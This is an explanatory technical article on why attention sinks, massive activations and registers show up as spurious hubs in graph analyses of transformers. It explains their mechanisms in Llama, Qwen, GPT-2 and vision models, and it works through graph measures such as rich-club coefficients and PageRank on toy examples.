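# Attention sinks and massive activations as spurious hubs in transformer connectivity graphs

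## What are the graphs, and what are sinks, massive activations and registers?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Some researchers study transformers the way neuroscientists study brains. They treat the components as nodes, draw an edge wherever two components interact or behave alike, and look for hubs, the nodes with unusually many or unusually strong edges. In a brain, a hub is a candidate for the place where information from different regions comes together. A transformer's hub may not play that role, because most trained transformers contain a few components that attract enormous shares of attention, or carry enormous values, on almost any text. These components can top a ranking of hubs without combining information for any task, and how they get there depends on how the graph is built.

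### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called its hidden state. Each coordinate of that vector is called a channel. Small models have several hundred channels and larger ones several thousand. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, and the running sum is called the residual stream. An extreme value from an early block therefore stays in the stream until a later block cancels it.

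Each block works on a rescaled copy of the stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant of this normalisation, which divides each token's vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of channels, so that every vector has the same length. If one channel is thousands of times larger than the rest, it makes up nearly all of the normalised vector and the others shrink towards zero.

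The feed-forward block handles each token on its own. Only attention moves information between tokens. An attention block consists of several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It then compares queries with keys:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right)$$

Row $i$ of the attention matrix $A$ holds the weights that token $i$ places on all tokens. The softmax makes the weights in each row add up to one. The causal mask $M$ removes all weight on later tokens, which leaves zeros above the diagonal. The head's output at token $i$ is the weighted sum of value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. With three tokens, a matrix might look like this:

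$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.7&0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the rows have fixed sums. A column's sum is its token's received attention, which is 2.5 for the first token, 0.3 for the second and 0.2 for the third.

### Four kinds of graph

Rubinov and Sporns (2010), in *Complex network measures of brain connectivity*, divide the edges of brain networks into anatomical edges (physical connections), functional edges (correlations in activity) and effective edges (direct or indirect causal influences). A functional edge can join two regions that no fibre connects. The distinction between functional and effective edges carries over to graphs of transformers, but attention adds a type of edge that doesn't exactly match any of the three.

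The most direct method uses the attention matrix itself as the graph, with tokens as nodes. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) turns each matrix into a complete undirected graph in which the distance between two tokens is one minus the attention weight between them. A token that receives heavy attention is then close to almost every other token. *GraphGhost* (2025) uses a column sum as a baseline measure of importance. It averages the heads of the final layer and adds up the attention that each input token receives from the answer tokens.

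Another recipe takes channels as nodes. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, run texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens through a model and record the value $h_{ik}$ of each channel $i$ at each token $k$. The edge between two channels is the Pearson correlation of their two series:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k (h_{ik}-\bar h_i)(h_{jk}-\bar h_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{ik}-\bar h_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{jk}-\bar h_j)^2}}$$

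They call the channels "neurons", and their hubs are the 50 channels with the highest degree in a graph averaged over many texts.

Nodes can also be heads or experts, the alternative feed-forward modules among which some models route each token. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) represent a head's activity by its query vector, averaged over the tokens of an answer. They measure how closely two heads' activities vary together across questions and keep only the strongest similarities as edges. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) represent the activity of each head or expert by the length of its output vector at each of 100 generated tokens. Their edges measure redundancy (information that either of two components carries alone) or synergy (information that only the two together carry).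 They work pair by pair because a full decomposition over all components is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes.

Effective-connectivity graphs rest on interventions or on estimates of direct contribution. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) ranks components by their contribution to one target neuron inside a feed-forward block. As a check, it keeps the top-ranked components at their actual values and replaces the direct contributions of the others with averages (mean ablation), without letting the change spread through the network. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sets the outputs of chosen heads to zero (zero ablation), or replaces them with averages from contrasting prompts, and lets the change spread through the rest of the model. The paper warns that a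 recovered effect does not prove that the chosen heads are sufficient by themselves.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token graph | Tokens | Attention weights | Directed, though some studies drop it |
| Channel graph | Channels of the hidden state | Correlation across tokens | None |
| Head or expert graph | Attention heads or experts | Similarity, redundancy or synergy of activity | Usually none |
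| Effective-connectivity graph | Neurons, heads or other components | Estimated causal effect | From cause to effect |

### Which way an edge points

When token 3 attends strongly to token 1, the head carries token 1's value vector to position 3. Information moves from 1 to 3, although "attends to" suggests the opposite direction, so it makes sense to draw the edge from the attended token $j$ to the attending token $i$, with weight $A_{ij}$. A token that receives a lot of attention then has strong outgoing edges, which makes it a source of information for others.

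This clashes with the word "sink". In the theory of flows, a sink takes in flow and gives none out. An attention sink receives attention, but information moves in the opposite direction to attention. The first token is the extreme case, because the causal mask leaves only one entry in its row, the 1 on the diagonal, so no information from other tokens can reach it. It may also pass little information on, since a large attention weight on a short value vector moves little. Reversing the edges can completely change rankings by in-degree or PageRank (a score that gives more weight to edges from important nodes), both of which *GraphGhost* reports for its own graphs.

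### Measures of hubs and of whole graphs

A toy graph has six nodes in two triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, joined by an edge between C and D. The figures for it are illustrative arithmetic, not published results.

The **degree** of a node is its number of edges, $k_i=\sum_j a_{ij}$, where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge exists and 0 otherwise. C and D have degree 3 and the others degree 2. **Strength** is the same sum over edge weights, $s_i=\sum_j w_{ij}$. Directed graphs have an incoming and an outgoing version of each. In the attention matrix above, the first token receives 2.5 in total attention, but its outgoing strength is 1.5 because these measures exclude self-connections, which are the diagonal entries. In a correlation graph, nearly every pair of nodes has a non-zero weight, so degree is informative only after the analyst removes the weak edges. Rubinov and Sporns point out that the threshold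 for removing edges is often arbitrary and advise repeating the analysis over a broad range of thresholds.

The **rich-club coefficient** is the density of edges among the nodes of degree above $k$:

$$\phi(k)=\frac{2E_{>k}}{N_{>k}(N_{>k}-1)}$$

Here $N_{>k}$ is the number of such nodes and $E_{>k}$ is the number of edges among them. In the toy graph, $\phi(2)=1$ because C and D are the only nodes above degree 2 and they share an edge. Zhou and Mondragón (2004) introduced the idea in *The Rich-Club Phenomenon In The Internet Topology*. They mapped 11,461 of the separately run networks that make up the Internet and found that the best-connected 1% had 32% of all possible links among themselves, compared with 5% in two standard models of network growth.

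That comparison turned out to be the wrong one. Colizza, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks*, showed that $\phi(k)$ rises with $k$ even in a completely random graph, simply because nodes with many edges are likelier to run into one another. For large uncorrelated networks it grows roughly as $k^2/(\langle k\rangle N)$, where $\langle k\rangle$ is the mean degree and $N$ the number of nodes. They therefore divide by the coefficient of a null model, a randomised graph with the same degrees:

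$$\rho(k)=\frac{\phi(k)}{\phi_{\text{ran}}(k)}$$

To make the null model, one picks two edges at random, swaps their end points and repeats this many times. Only a ratio above one is evidence of a rich club. The Internet, the network that prompted the idea, had no rich club by that test.

The null model can be computed exactly for the toy graph. There are 54 graphs on six labelled nodes with these degrees, and 42 of them contain the edge C–D, so $\phi_{\text{ran}}(2)$ is 0.78 and the ratio is 1.29. Although the ratio is above 1, it is weak evidence of a rich club because more than three quarters of the random graphs do just as well. The ratio should therefore be reported with the spread of the null distribution. The null model also takes the degrees as given, regardless of what produced them, which is its weakness for outlier channels.

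The **clustering coefficient** of a node is the share of its pairs of neighbours that are themselves neighbours, $C_i=2e_i/(k_i(k_i-1))$, with $e_i$ the number of edges among the neighbours. It is 1/3 for C and D, 1 for the other four, and 0.78 on average. **Global efficiency** averages the inverse of the shortest distance $d_{ij}$ over all pairs of the $n$ nodes:

$$E=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

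Seven pairs in the toy graph lie at distance 1, four at distance 2 and four at distance 3, which gives 0.69. The **small-world index**, in the form that Huang and colleagues use, compares both quantities with their averages in degree-preserving random graphs:

$$\mathrm{SWI}=\frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}}\cdot\frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}$$

For the toy graph, the random averages are 0.21 and 0.72, and the index is about 3.6. The excess over random comes entirely from clustering. Efficiency is slightly below random, so the graph's paths are not unusually short. Rubinov and Sporns warned of this problem in an earlier single-number index, which can indicate a small world even when a network is highly segregated and poorly integrated.

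The **participation coefficient** measures how evenly a node spreads its edges over communities, the groups of nodes with dense connections inside them:

$$P_i=1-\sum_m\left(\frac{k_i(m)}{k_i}\right)^2$$

Here $k_i(m)$ counts the edges from node $i$ into community $m$. If the two triangles are the communities, A scores 0 and C scores $1-(4/9+1/9)=0.44$. *Frequency-specific network topologies in the resting human brain* gives the usual cut-offs, which class a hub as provincial up to 0.30, as a connector from there up to 0.75, and as "kinless" above that. Huang and colleagues call the weighted version a bridge score.

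### Sinks, massive activations and registers

An attention sink, or sink token, is a token that receives a large share of attention from later tokens regardless of its meaning. It is most often the first token, and *Mind the Spike* (2026) attributes the attention it receives to its position rather than its content.

Massive activations are hidden-state values hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. They occur in a few channels at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state.

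A register is a token that stores values unrelated to the input at its position. Designers can add registers to a model, or the model can learn during training to use an ordinary token, such as a full stop, as one.

In one example from LLaMA2-7B, a layer's hidden states for a short sentence hold about 40,000 values. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that at most four of them were massive. These values were in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was 0.2.

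Sinks and massive activations usually fall on the same tokens, but they are separate phenomena. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by changing the normalisation and still kept the sinks. Massive activations also differ from channels that are fairly large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten such channels in LLaMA2-7B, and none were 1415 or 2533, the channels with massive activations. The term "outlier channel" covers both kinds, but they may affect a correlation graph differently.

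Registers are the most contested of these components. The researchers who proposed them for image models thought they gather information from the whole picture, which would make them real candidates for integrating it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found instead that the registers' values don't depend on the picture and that they act as fixed biases.

### What an integrative hub must do

An integrative hub receives varying information from several sources and passes on a combination that the task uses. No matter how many edges it has, a component is not an integrative hub if it holds the same value on every text, only relays a single source, or does not affect the answer.

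A high degree doesn't settle any of this. For example, a radio time signal that sets every clock in a country is a node with an edge to each clock. Because the clocks are in every region, the node has a high participation coefficient as well as a high degree, but it receives nothing from the clocks.

Neuroscientists had reasons to link rich clubs to integration. Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, describe brains in which the connections between modules run through a rich club. Deleting the links among the hubs reduced the complexity of the simulated activity by 1.5% to 4.8%, which was more than random deletions would explain in worm, cat and macaque, but not in humans. These networks were anatomical, so each edge was a physical route.

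Searches for hubs have a worse record in correlation graphs. Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013) argued in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks* that earlier searches by degree may have picked out parts of large brain systems, where a region correlates with many others merely because the system is big. Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2017), in *The diverse club*, compared the strongest fifth of nodes with the fifth that had the highest participation coefficients. In human brain networks, the two groups shared at most 23% of their possible members. As tasks engaged more communities, activity rose in the high-participation group (mean correlation 0.45) and fell in the high-strength group (−0.37), the opposite of what we would expect if high strength indicated integration.

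Synergy comes closer to the definition because it requires a combination. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of depth vision, where neither eye alone supplies the third dimension. But their measure compares the sizes of two heads' outputs, not the contents, and it does not show whether the model needs the combination. To find that out, they had to disable the heads and see what happened to the model's answers.

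## How do sink tokens, massive activations and registers arise?

In most current language models, massive activations appear first and attention sinks follow in the next layer. An early feed-forward block writes a few very large values at the first token. Normalisation then makes that token's vector nearly the same for every text, and many heads attend to it by default. Changes to the model's design or training can remove either phenomenon without removing the other.

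### An early block amplifies one direction

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced this chain in Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, and its massive activations appear in the output of block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer. Block 62 cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 creates them, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. The blocks in between contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected channels, so the residual stream carries the values almost unchanged through most of the network. A researcher who records only the final layer's output may therefore miss them.

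The feed-forward blocks in these models use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear functions of the normalised input $\tilde h$:

$$F(\tilde h)=W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it has almost no effect at the tokens that acquire massive activations. Without it, each output channel $k$ is a quadratic function of the input, which a symmetric matrix $S_k$ describes. In a few channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of that matrix is far larger than the rest, which leaves

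$$F(\tilde h)_k\approx\tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h\approx\lambda_k\,(s^\top\tilde h)^2$$

Here $s$ is the eigenvector with the large eigenvalue. The output scales with the square of the input's component along $s$. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so their outputs are not unusually large.

The affected channels all have nearly the same $s$, so a single alignment makes them spike together, and the ratio between any two of them stays close to $\lambda_k/\lambda_l$. If one channel's gain is three times another's, its value is about three times as large both at the first token and at a full stop later in the text. Correlation ignores scale, so in a graph of channels, one such token in a text can make the two look like near-duplicates.

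*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this to unit 7890 in the same block of LLaMA2-7B. The unit has exceptionally large input weights and responds strongly only to the first token. Its output goes almost entirely into a few channels, including 2533, one of the two where the 2024 study of LLaMA2-7B found massive activations.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, describe an equally sudden onset at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. In their account, the normalisation before the feed-forward block already favours the first token, because the learned scaling factors are large in the channels where that token is strong. The feed-forward block then supplies most of the growth. They report such a layer in every model family they examined, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B builds up its massive activations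 in two feed-forward blocks, 8 and 10, rather than one.

### Normalisation turns the token into a fixed target

Attention blocks work on normalised vectors. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 channels, these vectors all have length 64. For example, if a token has one value of 2,000 and values of about 0.2 everywhere else, the large value becomes about 64 after normalisation and the others become about 0.006. At an ordinary token, where all values are about 0.2, each becomes about 1. The channels that distinguish one token from another are therefore more than 150 times weaker at the token with the massive activation.

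Only a few large channels remain, in fixed proportions, so the vector is nearly the same every time. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of the affected tokens varied before the amplifying block but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

Each head computes a token's key by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix. Since only a few channels matter, the key depends on only a few rows of the matrix and stays almost constant from text to text. A sink forms in heads where the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the head attends to the token with this key by default. In other heads, the queries are not consistently closer to either, and attention depends on the content of the text.

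Li and colleagues checked this in the layer of LLaMA2-7B where the sink first appears. In heads where the main direction of the query matrix lined up with the sink token's key, nearly every token's score for the sink was positive.

### Why the first token?

Whether a token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in a model's vocabulary at the start of the input and counted how many developed massive activations. The share ranged from 98.40% in two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in two Qwen3 models, with three Llama models in between. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values. At later positions, the same vocabulary tokens rarely developed massive activations.

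They attribute this to the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. At that position, an attention block then reduces to a linear map that is the same for every prompt, and the map's trained weights turn almost any first token towards $s$. Later tokens receive mixtures of other tokens' value vectors. Full stops and line breaks can receive less of this mixture because, in early blocks, many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

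Li and colleagues tested the role of isolation in LLaMA2-7B and Llama-3-8B. When they blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, it became a new sink. In their explanation, an average of many value vectors varies less than a single value vector, so the first token's attention output stands out. Amplifying the deviation of another token's output from the average output also turned that token into a sink. Multiplying its whole output by the same factor did not make it a sink.

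Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, put more weight on the length of the output. Suppose that every value vector has length 1 and that two different ones have an average cosine similarity of $\alpha^2$. A head that gives them weights $p_i$ then produces an output $c$ with expected squared length

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2=\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i^2$$

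The sum of squared attention weights reaches its maximum of 1 when all the weight falls on one token, as it must at the first position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at position 64. Peng and colleagues conclude that later feed-forward blocks detect and amplify this difference. However, in a control experiment by Li and colleagues, a longer output did not create a sink, which suggests that length alone is not enough. The output's distance from the average seems to matter more.

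Many models also put a special start token before every text, so the sink could depend on that token or on the first position. Peng and colleagues removed the start token and measured the share of heads that gave the first position more than 0.3 of their attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the first two layers changed noticeably. From the third layer on, the share was 95.39% with the start token and 95.35% without it. In Mistral-7B, the share over all layers fell from 87.45% to 1.87%. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding attention window, which hides the first token from later ones once a text is long enough. They think Mistral therefore never learned a sink tied to position and relies on the start token's embedding instead.

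### One circuit or several?

GPT-2 produces the same result through a different mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied the 124-million-parameter version, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into one with massive values in channels 138, 378 and 447. Every query in GPT-2 also includes a constant query bias, which in most deep layers aligns with the key that those three channels produce. This alignment raises the first token's attention score by the same amount for every query, whatever the text.

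They disabled the parts one at a time and measured how much attention tokens in the second half of an input gave to the first token. The normal value was 0.563. Replacing the first position vector with the second one lowered it to 0.017, and removing the query biases lowered it to 0.251. Zeroing the key weights for the three massive channels lowered it to 0.367, while zeroing three random channels changed nothing. Erasing the first token's embedding barely changed it, at 0.561. The position vector is therefore the main cause of the sink in GPT-2. Other components must contribute, because a weaker sink survived most of these interventions.

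Llama models have strong sinks even though they have neither learned position vectors nor query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no universal circuit exists, and the evidence from Mistral supports this. Sudden amplification by a feed-forward block isn't necessary either. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with attention layers in place of all its feed-forward blocks, it still developed sinks, and its largest activation grew gradually to 637 over several layers. The accounts agree that the first token ends up with a distinctive representation, whose key many heads favour on any text. A method that looks for particular channels or weights in one model may find nothing in another.

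### Why are the values so large?

Normalisation removes the size of a vector before any block uses it, so the forward computation gives little reason for values in the thousands. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in training. Training adjusts a model by sending gradients backwards through the network, and the attention weights direct these gradients just as they direct information forwards. If $g_i$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $i$, the value vector of token $j$ receives

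$$\nabla_{v_j}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i\ge j}A_{ij}\,g_i$$

The weights in this sum are column $j$ of the attention matrix, and they add up to the attention that token $j$ receives. A sink token therefore collects gradients from nearly the whole text. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens in Qwen, Llama and GLM models and in models that Chen and colleagues trained themselves.

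During backpropagation, normalisation shrinks the gradient roughly in proportion to the size of the token's vector, so a massive activation damps the excess gradient. Chen and colleagues propose that training enlarges these activations for that reason, and they tested this by adding another way to damp the gradients. Their modification, V-scale, shrinks value vectors that are already short, as those of sink tokens usually are, and reduces the gradients that pass through them. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the median gradient ratio for the first token fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The massive activations became much smaller, but the sinks remained.

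V-scale also changes the forward computation, but massive activations shrank even in a control model where only the gradients were changed. This is good causal evidence, although it comes from Llama-like models of at most 1 billion parameters. Sinks therefore help produce massive activations during training, even though massive activations help produce sinks in a finished model.

### Models with one and not the other

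The clearest evidence that attention sinks and massive activations can occur separately comes from Llama-style models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained from scratch. The standard version had 7 billion parameters, and most of the models were trained on 100 billion tokens of text. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

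| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Input-dependent gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One input-dependent gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
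| Fixed gate per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The standard model uses pre-norm, which normalises each block's input but not its output. Sandwich normalisation also normalises the output, which limits what a block can add to the residual stream. In the queries-and-keys version, the input normalisation applies only to queries and keys. This version's largest activation is 92, below the 2024 study's threshold of 100 for massive activations, yet its sink ratio is almost the same as the standard model's. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a bounded function that acts on each channel separately, so one huge channel cannot shrink the others to almost nothing. The DynamicTanh model has small activations and the highest sink ratio of the four normalisation designs.

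Sinks therefore do not need massive activations. The DynamicTanh model still uses the first token as its sink, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not identify the mechanism that replaces the usual one. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* offers a hint, reporting that removing the sink token's value vector could bring back sinks in models whose massive activations had been entirely suppressed.

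The opposite separation, losing sinks while keeping massive activations, is less certain. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% and the largest activation rose tenfold. They infer that sinks mainly serve predictions from short contexts. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, where this model had no training loss, so the low figure may not reflect its behaviour on long texts, though this is a suspicion and not a published finding.

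Other settings also affected sinks and massive activations differently. Turning off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. Once a few channels dominate the normalised vector, further growth adds almost nothing to the sink. Shrinking each head from 128 dimensions to 8 cut the sink ratio to 4.1%, which fits the idea that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and halved the largest activation, to 1,848.

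The absence of massive activations therefore does not rule out attention sinks, or vice versa. For example, a model with sandwich normalisation could have a dominant token in its attention graph but no extreme channels in its correlation graph.

### What gates change

Letting each head reduce its own output removes sinks more effectively. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each coordinate of each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's hidden state. They trained models with up to 15 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% on average across layers, and from 83% to 4% in one layer. Performance improved slightly, with perplexity in the 15-billion-parameter model falling from 6.03 to 5.76.

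In the table, a gate that depends on the current hidden state nearly eliminates sinks if each head or channel has its own gate. A fixed gate barely changes them. A single gate for all heads removes most of the massive activation but leaves a sink ratio of 31.2%, so a model described as "gated" may still have sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that sinks substitute for gates.

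Gates may suppress massive activations by weakening gradients. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows that a gate after attention weakens the gradients that reach value vectors through the columns of sink tokens. V-scale weakens the same gradients and shrinks massive activations but leaves the sinks in place.

Strengthening sinks improved accuracy about as much as removing them in one experiment, so the better scores of gated models do not prove that sinks are harmful. Peng and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and compared gating with a method that strengthens sinks by reserving some channels for the first token. At one learning rate, 54.11% of heads in the standard model had a sink at the first token, compared with 0.51% in the gated model and 71.27% in the model with reserved channels. Average accuracy on five tasks was 52.26% for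 the standard model, 54.55% with gates and 54.60% with reserved channels.

### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They usually have no causal mask, so no patch is restricted to attending only to itself, as the first token of a text is under such a mask. Yet Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found similar outliers in vision transformers. In the largest version of the image model DINOv2, most patch tokens had output vectors of length 0 to 100, but 2.37% had lengths above 150. These tokens stood out from about layer 15 of 40 onwards. They appeared only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

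The outliers fell on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, often plain background, and the model overwrote much of the information these tokens had held. A simple classifier correctly predicted a patch's position from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. Darcet and colleagues suggested that large models learn to reuse redundant patches as storage. When they trained models with a few added registers, the outliers disappeared from the image. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training cause the outliers.

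Counts of such tokens depend on the cut-off. Darcet and colleagues set the cut-off at 150 by hand because token lengths in DINOv2 fell into two separate groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the longest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. That rule finds outliers in every model, even one with no separate group of long tokens, so its counts cannot show that a model uses patches as registers.

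In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that outliers in the image model OpenCLIP appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and that strong attention to them follows. Fewer than ten units inside that block had consistently high activity at the outlier patches across 1,000 images. These "register neurons", as the paper calls them, are units inside a feed-forward block, like unit 7890 in LLaMA2-7B, not channels of the hidden state. As in language models, a few feed-forward units create the extreme token and the attention comes afterwards, but the trigger is redundant patches rather than the first position.

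To test whether these units caused the outliers, Jiang and colleagues copied each unit's highest activity to a patch of their choice and set it to zero everywhere else. Both the outlier and the attention moved to that patch. They could also place outliers on several patches at once, for example in the shape of a heart. The same intervention on random units had little effect.

Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers out of the image, into an added token that started as a vector of zeros. OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying images without task-specific training stayed the same. When they instead switched the units off without moving the outliers elsewhere, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model therefore needs the outliers, but not at any particular patch. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) stresses that such a test-time register involves no retraining,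 unlike the registers of Darcet and colleagues.

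## Why does the first token dominate graphs of tokens?

In a causal language model, the first token usually receives more attention than any other. Every later token can attend to it, so it receives slightly more attention even before training, and training makes this difference many times larger. Measures based on random walks single out the first token whether or not the model has been trained, because the causal mask prevents walks from moving to later tokens, so they all end at the first.

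### The mask makes a small hub and training a large one

Suppose a model has learned nothing, so that each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Row $i$ of the attention matrix then contains $i$ weights of $1/i$. Token $j$ gets a share of row $j$ and of every later row, so its received attention in a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\sum_{i=j}^{T}\frac{1}{i}=H_T-H_{j-1}$$

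Here $H_n=1+1/2+\dots+1/n$ is the $n$-th harmonic number, and $H_0=0$. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves the same formula with tokens numbered from zero.

The table applies it to a text of 512 tokens. The right-hand column assumes that every later token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the remaining tokens it can attend to, including itself. These figures are illustrative calculations, not published results.

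| Token | Received attention, untrained | Received attention, learned sink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 410 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 512 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |

Each of the 512 rows adds up to 1, so the average over all tokens is 1 in both cases. The mask alone gives the first token about seven times that average, and the learned sink raises this by a factor of 60. The gap widens as the text gets longer. At 100,000 tokens, the first token would receive about 12 from the mask alone and about 80,000 with the learned sink.

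Real models lie between the two columns. With the average shares that Qiu and colleagues measured, the first token in a 512-token text would receive total attention of about 25 with gates and 240 without them, so even in the gated model it would receive more than the mask explains.

Dividing each column sum by the number of tokens that can attend to that position removes much of the mask's effect. In an untrained model, the first token's sum is about 3,500 times the last token's, but its average is only 6.8 times as high. The learned sink's average is still 0.8. The choice of rows also matters. *GraphGhost*'s baseline counts only the rows of answer tokens, all of which can attend to the whole input. An untrained model would give every input token the same score on that measure, so any lead the first token has comes from training.

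### Random walks end at the first token

Some measures of importance, such as PageRank, use the attention matrix to define a random walk in which a walker at token $i$ moves to token $j$ with probability $A_{ij}$. Attention rollout also treats attention this way, multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to the output.

Under a causal mask, the walker can only stay where it is or move to an earlier token. Once it reaches the first token, it cannot leave, because the only nonzero entry in that row is the 1 on the diagonal. The first token is therefore an absorbing state. Softmax gives every visible token some positive weight, so a walker at any other token will eventually move towards the start.

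Three steps are enough to show this with the three-token matrix from the introduction to attention:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.7&0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.992&0.008&0\\0.980&0.012&0.008\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of $A^3$ gives the walker's probability of being at each token after three steps, and nearly all of that probability is already on the first token. With more steps, every row approaches $(1,0,0)$.

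A long random walk gives the first token a score of 1 with or without a learned sink. If attention is uniform, a walker that starts at the last of 512 tokens takes $1+H_{511}$, or about 7.8, steps on average to reach the first token. With a sink weight of 0.8, it takes 1.25. After 32 steps of uniform attention, one for each attention layer in LLaMA2-7B, the chance that the walker is still elsewhere is about one in eight million. The first token's column sum does distinguish the two cases, since it is 6.8 under uniform attention and 410 with the sink.

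PageRank usually restarts the walk at a random node with a probability of 15% at each step, which reduces the effect of such traps but does not eliminate it. In a text of 512 tokens, the first token's PageRank would be about 0.37 with uniform attention and 0.82 with the learned sink, compared with 0.002 for an average token.

Reversing the edges does not help either. If the walker follows the direction in which information moves, it can only stay where it is or move to a later token, so the last token becomes the absorbing state. The mask determines where the walk ends in both directions.

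### Centre nodes and the drift towards early tokens

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result, in which the attention weights may differ from layer to layer. In its graph, an edge runs from token $j$ to token $i$ if $i$ may attend to $j$, and a centre node is a token with paths to every other token. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only centre node.

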